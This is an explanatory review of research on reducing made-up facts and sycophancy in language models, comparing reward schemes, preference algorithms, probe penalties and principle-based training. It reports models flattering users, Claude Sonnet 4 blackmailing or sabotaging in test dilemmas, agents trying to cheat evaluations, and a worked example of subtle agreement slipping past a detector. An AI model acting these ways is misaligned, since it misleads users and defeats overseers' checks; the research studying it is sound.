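Chen and colleagues also tested general skills. For comparison, they trained the same model with two other rewards: the share of claims that the web pages supported, and an AI judge's score for overall quality.

| Qwen3-8B | Before | Quality judge | Share of supported claims | No contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims in long answers (lower is better) | 61.9% | 65.4% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
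| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 92.8 | 88.1 | 92.2 | 93.4 |
| Harder mathematics (Minerva) | 80.7 | 77.7 | 79.0 | 82.3 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 83.5 | 83.8 | 83.4 | 86.1 |
| Code (MBPP) | 67.4 | 66.3 | 66.9 | 67.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.2 | 82.2 | 88.7 | 85.2 |
| Chat quality (AlpacaEval) | 54.7 | 55.0 | 42.2 | 53.9 |

With the no-contradictions reward, mathematics and code scores rose slightly and instruction following fell by 2 points. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the average over ten tests of general skills fell from 58.7 to 58.2. The reward for general quality did worse on nearly every measure. It increased false claims and lowered scores in school mathematics and instruction following by about 5 points each. When the researchers corrected a factual error in a sample answer, the quality judge raised the answer's score by only 0.1 out of 10.

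The reward for supported claims left mathematics and code performance roughly unchanged but cut the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points. AlpacaEval uses an AI judge to approximate human preferences, so the drop nominally reflects lower approval rather than lower ability. Users would still have reason to object, because the trained model's answers had become more superficial.

These figures probably understate the risk to a less careful developer. Chen and colleagues stopped training if any test of general skills fell by more than 10%, which almost rules out a large loss. The comparison runs may not have followed the same rule, since one ended with a 23% drop. Still, the no-contradictions run removed about 40% of the model's false claims with very little loss of general skills. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model must get worse at mathematics or code to become more factually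 accurate.

### Preference methods compared

Developers who have only preference data can still affect accuracy through their choice of algorithm. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) compared four algorithms on an old 7-billion-parameter Llama model in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, a student workshop paper from the language technology conference EACL. PPO is the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The other three, DPO, KTO and ORPO, don't use a separate reward model. KTO needs only a good or bad label for each answer, and ORPO combines preference training with supervised imitation.

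A larger Llama model compared each answer with a reference answer. The first three columns give the share of answers it judged no worse than the reference.

| Method | Factuality, familiar prompts | Factuality, new prompts | Conciseness, new prompts | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 74.0% | 60.5% | 48.7% | 58.1% |
| PPO | 77.6% | 58.9% | 56.1% | 17.9% |
| ORPO | 77.6% | 62.1% | 44.1% | 41.6% |
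| DPO | 76.5% | 66.2% | 25.6% | 11.0% |
| KTO | 79.7% | 66.9% | 31.9% | 28.6% |

On new prompts, DPO and KTO scored 6 points higher than the supervised model, and PPO's small deficit could easily be chance. But DPO and KTO also wrote the most verbose answers, and Janiak and colleagues define factuality as accuracy and completeness together, so these answers may have scored higher for completeness without being any more accurate. The table therefore gives no clear reason to prefer one algorithm for truthfulness, though it is evidence against the idea that preference training always lowers factual quality. DPO also did well on both factuality and safety, so the two aims didn't conflict here.

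### Fewer made-up facts, weaker refusals

Truthfulness and refusal of harmful requests may conflict in other cases. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of a small Llama model to make it more truthful and found that it also complied with more harmful requests. Slight changes had little effect on either behaviour, but stronger ones affected both. The researchers attribute this to attention heads that contribute to both made-up answers and refusals, so suppressing made-up answers also weakens refusals. Ordinary training on harmless questions also weakened refusals, which they explain in the same way.

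Their remedy, like the methods for protecting other skills, uses projection to keep further training from disturbing refusals. In their tests, a model trained this way learned the new task and continued to refuse.

These results came from editing a model's internals and from supervised training, not from rewarding truth, so they don't show that TruthRL or a calibration reward would have the same side effect. But there is also little evidence that they wouldn't, because the test suites that Chen's and Damani's teams used contain no harmful requests and so could not have detected a loss of refusals.

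### Questions without a checkable answer

All of these rewards require a source to check answers against. TruthRL and the calibration reward need a reference answer. Chen and colleagues need only web pages, but they started from real conversations with chatbots, kept those with verifiable facts, and discarded any for which they found fewer than three relevant pages. Their checker looks only for contradictions, so the model isn't penalized for inventing a detail that no page mentions.

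That filter would remove many of the questions people ask. Someone who wants to know whether to leave a job may get a reply with a few checkable facts, such as the legal notice period, but a web page can't be used to check whether leaving is wise. The advice is then graded only by whatever other reward the developer uses, often a model of human preferences. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, checks long answers against a list of facts but adds a preference reward to keep them readable. A reply could pass every factual check and still earn extra reward for telling the user they were right.

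## Removing the reward for agreement, and what that costs

When a source can't settle the question, developers can try to reduce the influence of the user's opinion directly. They can change the training examples or the raters, lower the reward for answers that pander to the user, or alter the model's internal activity.

Any of these changes could make the model less capable or less popular. It could also make the model contradict users who are right. A sycophancy test in which the user is always wrong won't reveal this over-correction.

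Suppose users are right 80% of the time, and a model agrees with 95% of their correct claims and 40% of their false ones. It responds correctly 88% of the time. A developer trains it with a penalty of 0.5 on every answer that agrees, whether or not the user is right. With β = 4, this multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(−4 × 0.5), or about 0.14. Agreement with false claims falls from 40% to 8%, but agreement with correct claims also falls, from 95% to 72%, so the model responds correctly only 76% of the time. If the penalty applied only when the user was wrong, the model would respond correctly 94% of the time.

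### Examples in which the user's opinion is irrelevant

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind proposed an early remedy in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. They tested four versions of Flan-PaLM, a model trained to follow instructions. All but the smallest almost always disagreed with false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446, but the models tended to agree when the user claimed to be a professor of mathematics and endorsed the sum.

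The researchers made training examples by turning labelled text from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with each claim at random. The correct response depended only on the claim, so a model gained nothing by following the user's opinion.

The researchers also tested each model on the claims without a user's opinion and discarded the claims it got wrong. If a model can't distinguish true claims from false ones, the correct responses follow no pattern it can learn, and training may teach it to respond randomly. They then mixed the remaining examples with ordinary instruction data and trained each model for 1,000 steps, which took 20 minutes for the smallest model and six hours for the largest.

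After training, the models repeated the user's view on questions of opinion 4.7% to 10% less often. The three larger models rejected nearly all the false sums, even when the professor endorsed them. The smallest model began agreeing with every false sum, possibly because it had learned too little for the filtering to work.

Training on the sycophancy data did no detectable damage to general ability. Scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, changed by between −1.6% and +0.6%, compared with between −3.6% and +0.7% after the same amount of extra training on ordinary instructions.

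There is less evidence about over-correction. Every sum in the test was false, so a model that rejected all sums would have scored 100%. Wei, Huang and colleagues left out correct sums because the models, especially the small ones, couldn't reliably recognise them even without a user's opinion in the prompt. The training data gave some protection against over-correction, since the invented users were right about half the time and the model had to agree with them when they were. The researchers didn't measure whether people liked the retrained models less.

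All the training prompts followed one template, and sycophancy fell most on the opinion test that resembled this template. The researchers describe the smaller reductions on two other opinion tests as non-negligible, while *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) describes the same results as a failure to generalise. The UK AI Security Institute found that the type of input, its perspective and how certain the user claims to be all affect how sycophantic a model is. Success with one template is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary conversations.

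### Raters who didn't ask the question

Developers could also have people rate only answers to other people's prompts. This should reduce the reward for agreement if Shapira and colleagues' untested conjecture about self-agreement is right. The effects of this change on ability, over-correction and approval are also unknown.

There is no obvious reason why removing the reward for agreement would reduce a model's ability, since the training method stays the same. Over-correction is a more plausible risk. A user who says that their manager ignores written complaints probably knows this better than a rater does, but a rater who doubts the claim might reward an answer that disputes it. The model would also be learning to satisfy raters rather than the users asking, so users may well approve of its answers somewhat less.

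### A penalty from inside the reward model

Reward models still tend to favour agreement. According to the essay *Yes boss the AI that always agrees with you is not helping*, most of the models that Fein and colleagues tested in 2026 sided with a user's wrong answer more than 24% of the time, and one did so 60% of the time.

Papadatos and Freedman tried to correct this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. They labelled about 400 replies as sycophantic or not, and recorded the reward model's activations as it processed each one. They then trained the probe to turn those activations into a score, S, which is positive for sycophantic replies. The new reward is

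R − λS

where R is the original reward and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a flattering comment on a poem has R = 2.0 and S = 3, while a frank one has R = 1.6 and S = −1. With λ = 0.2, the flattering comment scores 1.4 and the frank one 1.8, so the frank one wins.

In the first dataset, every reply that agreed with the user counted as sycophantic, so a probe trained only on that dataset would have penalised all agreement, even with a user who says the Earth is round. The researchers therefore added questions with right answers. In these, they labelled a reply as sycophantic only if the user and the assistant were both wrong.

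To test the penalty, they had a chatbot write up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and kept the one with the highest reward. GPT-4 then judged how often the comments became more positive when the user claimed to like the poem, and how often they did so when the user claimed to dislike it. The difference between the two rates, the positivity gap, is zero if the user's opinion has no effect. One finished chatbot, Starling-LM, had rates of 70% and 7%, a gap of 63 points.

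With UltraRM, a reward model trained partly on human preferences, the gap grew as there were more comments to choose from, but with the probe's penalty it shrank. A second reward model, trained only on AI-generated preferences, reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, though the penalty reduced it further.

One weakness of the test is that the probe may have learned partly to detect strong opinions. In the poem examples used to train it, the sycophantic comment was positive or negative to match the user's opinion, while the other comment was always neutral. If so, choosing blander comments would also shrink the gap. The researchers didn't test whether the penalty made answers less accurate when users were right, and they left its effect on performance to later research.

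They didn't measure approval either, but the penalty can't raise the approval that the reward model predicts, because best-of-N without the penalty already picks the highest-scoring answer. In the example above, choosing the frank comment gives up 0.4 points of reward, which means raters would prefer the flattering one about 60% of the time. Real users might react differently, especially if they later learned the praise was undeserved.

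### When the detector misses some agreement

A developer could replace the probe with a judge, another language model that classifies each answer as pandering or not. Either detector will miss some of the subtler agreement, and how much this matters depends on how hard the developer optimises.

Suppose that when users make a false claim, a model openly agrees 28% of the time, subtly agrees 2% of the time and corrects them the other 70%. Both kinds of agreement earn 0.5 points more reward than a correction. The developer subtracts 1 point whenever a detector finds agreement, but the detector recognises only open agreement.

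| Response to a false claim | Before training | After, β = 2 | After, β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open agreement | 28% | 12% | 0.3% |
| Subtle agreement | 2% | 6% | 61% |
| Correction | 70% | 82% | 39% |

Light training reduces total agreement from 30% to 18%. Heavy training raises it to 61%, but the detector finds almost none of it. The penalty still limits agreement, which would reach 96% at β = 8 without it. But a developer who relied on the detector would believe the problem had gone away.

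Papadatos and Freedman chose the best of 32 comments, which is a mild test of this danger. A kind of evasive answer that a model writes once in a thousand attempts will rarely appear among 32, but reinforcement learning can make it common. The researchers cite evidence that probes can be brittle and call for more work on their robustness. The theoretically smallest penalty has the same weakness because it also needs a detector. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping a second, different detector out of training and using it only for tests.

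### Written principles in place of taste

Another approach is to reward answers for following written principles rather than for pleasing raters. Anthropic introduced a version of this in 2022 as "constitutional AI". A model revises its answers to fit a list of principles, then judges which of two answers fits a principle better. Those judgements replace human ratings in training the reward model. A principle can require the assistant to correct a mistake even if the user won't like being corrected. The result still depends on the model doing the judging, which may be sycophantic too.

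In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared several ways of using such principles. Their tests, which did not measure sycophancy, put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it did so in 22% of cases on average. The researchers then trained it further on different sets of example conversations.

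| Additional training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, keeping only good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that explain their ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

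For the second row, an AI judge removed the conversations in which the assistant misbehaved. The researchers also tried selecting conversations with the preference model they used for RLHF, but this worked even less well. They think this model was a poor measure of how an assistant should behave in such situations.

To produce the advice data, Claude drafted an answer to each user, then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, its written statement of how Claude should behave, and rewrote the answer to fit. When the researchers left out the rewrite, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. So the written principles made a large difference even though the same model produced the answers.

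The same process could be used for sycophancy, by writing prompts in which users hold mistaken views and rewriting the answers to explain why agreeing would be wrong. The published results don't show whether this would work, because they measure misbehaviour in dilemmas, not agreement with users. They also don't show how the training affected the model's general ability or users' opinion of it.

### Steering the model's activity

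Activation steering changes the model's internal state as it writes. Researchers compare the model's activations on sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies at one layer, and take the difference between the averages:

v = average(h for sycophantic replies) − average(h for other replies)

Here h is the list of numbers that make up the model's internal state at that layer. Replacing h with h − c·v should make the model less sycophantic, and c sets the strength of the change. Researchers use the term "persona vectors" for directions like v that correspond to character traits.

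Early results were mixed. Papadatos and Freedman describe an experiment by Nina Rimsky and colleagues on two Llama 2 chatbots. Subtracting the vector reduced sycophancy but, unexpectedly, so did adding it, which suggests that the vector probably doesn't isolate sycophancy. The method also generalised poorly to open-ended questions. Steering can have side effects too. Mahmoud and colleagues used it to make a model more truthful, but it also weakened the model's refusals.

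A newer method uses steering only to generate training examples, so the trained model needs no steering when it talks to users. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude agents looked for ways to fix ten faults, including sycophancy, by reading earlier research, proposing methods, training models and testing them. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals involved training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents used steering to produce those answers, which gave cleaner examples than standard prompting methods.

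Anthropic rejected any method that reduced general ability on a fixed set of tests, and the agents found an acceptable remedy for each of the ten faults. The remedies closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, depending on the fault. The best ones also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is better evidence of preserved ability than most sycophancy research provides, although Anthropic acknowledges that the remedies may have harmed abilities it didn't test.

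The agents also had an incentive to exploit the tests. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 agent transcripts, and may have missed others. Anthropic's announcement does not report users' approval or how the models treated users who were right.

### How far the training carries over

A remedy for sycophancy has to work in conversations unlike its training examples. Kutasov and colleagues achieved this for a different fault by training Claude to advise people in difficult situations. This training reduced misbehaviour when Claude itself faced a dilemma and could act with software tools. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated check than models trained on dilemmas like those in the tests.

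Training a model on situations close to a test can do harm by hiding a wider problem without fixing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, a model trained to stand firm after "Are you sure?" might get an excellent score on that test and still take the user's side in every family quarrel.

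Evidence on training models with documents rather than conversations is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems, which reduced blackmail in their tests from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that in its model, documents about aligned and misaligned AI led to similar scores on realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. The models and documents differed, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they show that the method doesn't always work.

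Writing from inside Anthropic in December, Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, in which training on examples like the tests generalised badly but some other data did much better.

Later training could also undo a remedy for sycophancy. Suppose new examples reduce a model's agreement with false claims from 30% to 5%, but the developer then runs a preference stage in which the reward is still 0.5 higher for agreement than for correction. With β = 4, this multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 7.4, raising the rate to 28%. The improvement may not last unless the developer also corrects the reward. Anthropic didn't test whether its automated remedies survive extensive reinforcement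 learning on other tasks.

### Do people like the model less?

None of these experiments measured whether users liked the corrected model less. Cheng and colleagues found a preference for flattery, but their alternative was a harshly critical chatbot, which goes well beyond removing a bias, so their finding doesn't show how users would react to a corrected model. If Conlon and Schwardmann are right that current models may already be close to the level of agreement people like best, removing much of that agreement would reduce approval somewhat.

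Removing the reward for agreement may have little downside when users eventually find out who was right, as the buyers in the simulated shop did. A person asking for advice about a quarrel may never get such clear feedback.

Tone makes user approval harder to interpret. A model can correct someone kindly, but training it to disagree may also make it curt, much as the "cold" fine-tuning used as a control for warmth changed the model's manner. Users might then dislike the tone rather than the correction. A fair comparison would use two versions of a model that have the same tone and answer length and differ only in whether they endorse users' mistakes.

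It would also report ratings separately for users who were right and users who were wrong. Lower ratings from users who were wrong might only mean that they disliked being corrected. Lower ratings from users who were right could mean that the model had started to contradict them, and so had lost accuracy as well as approval.
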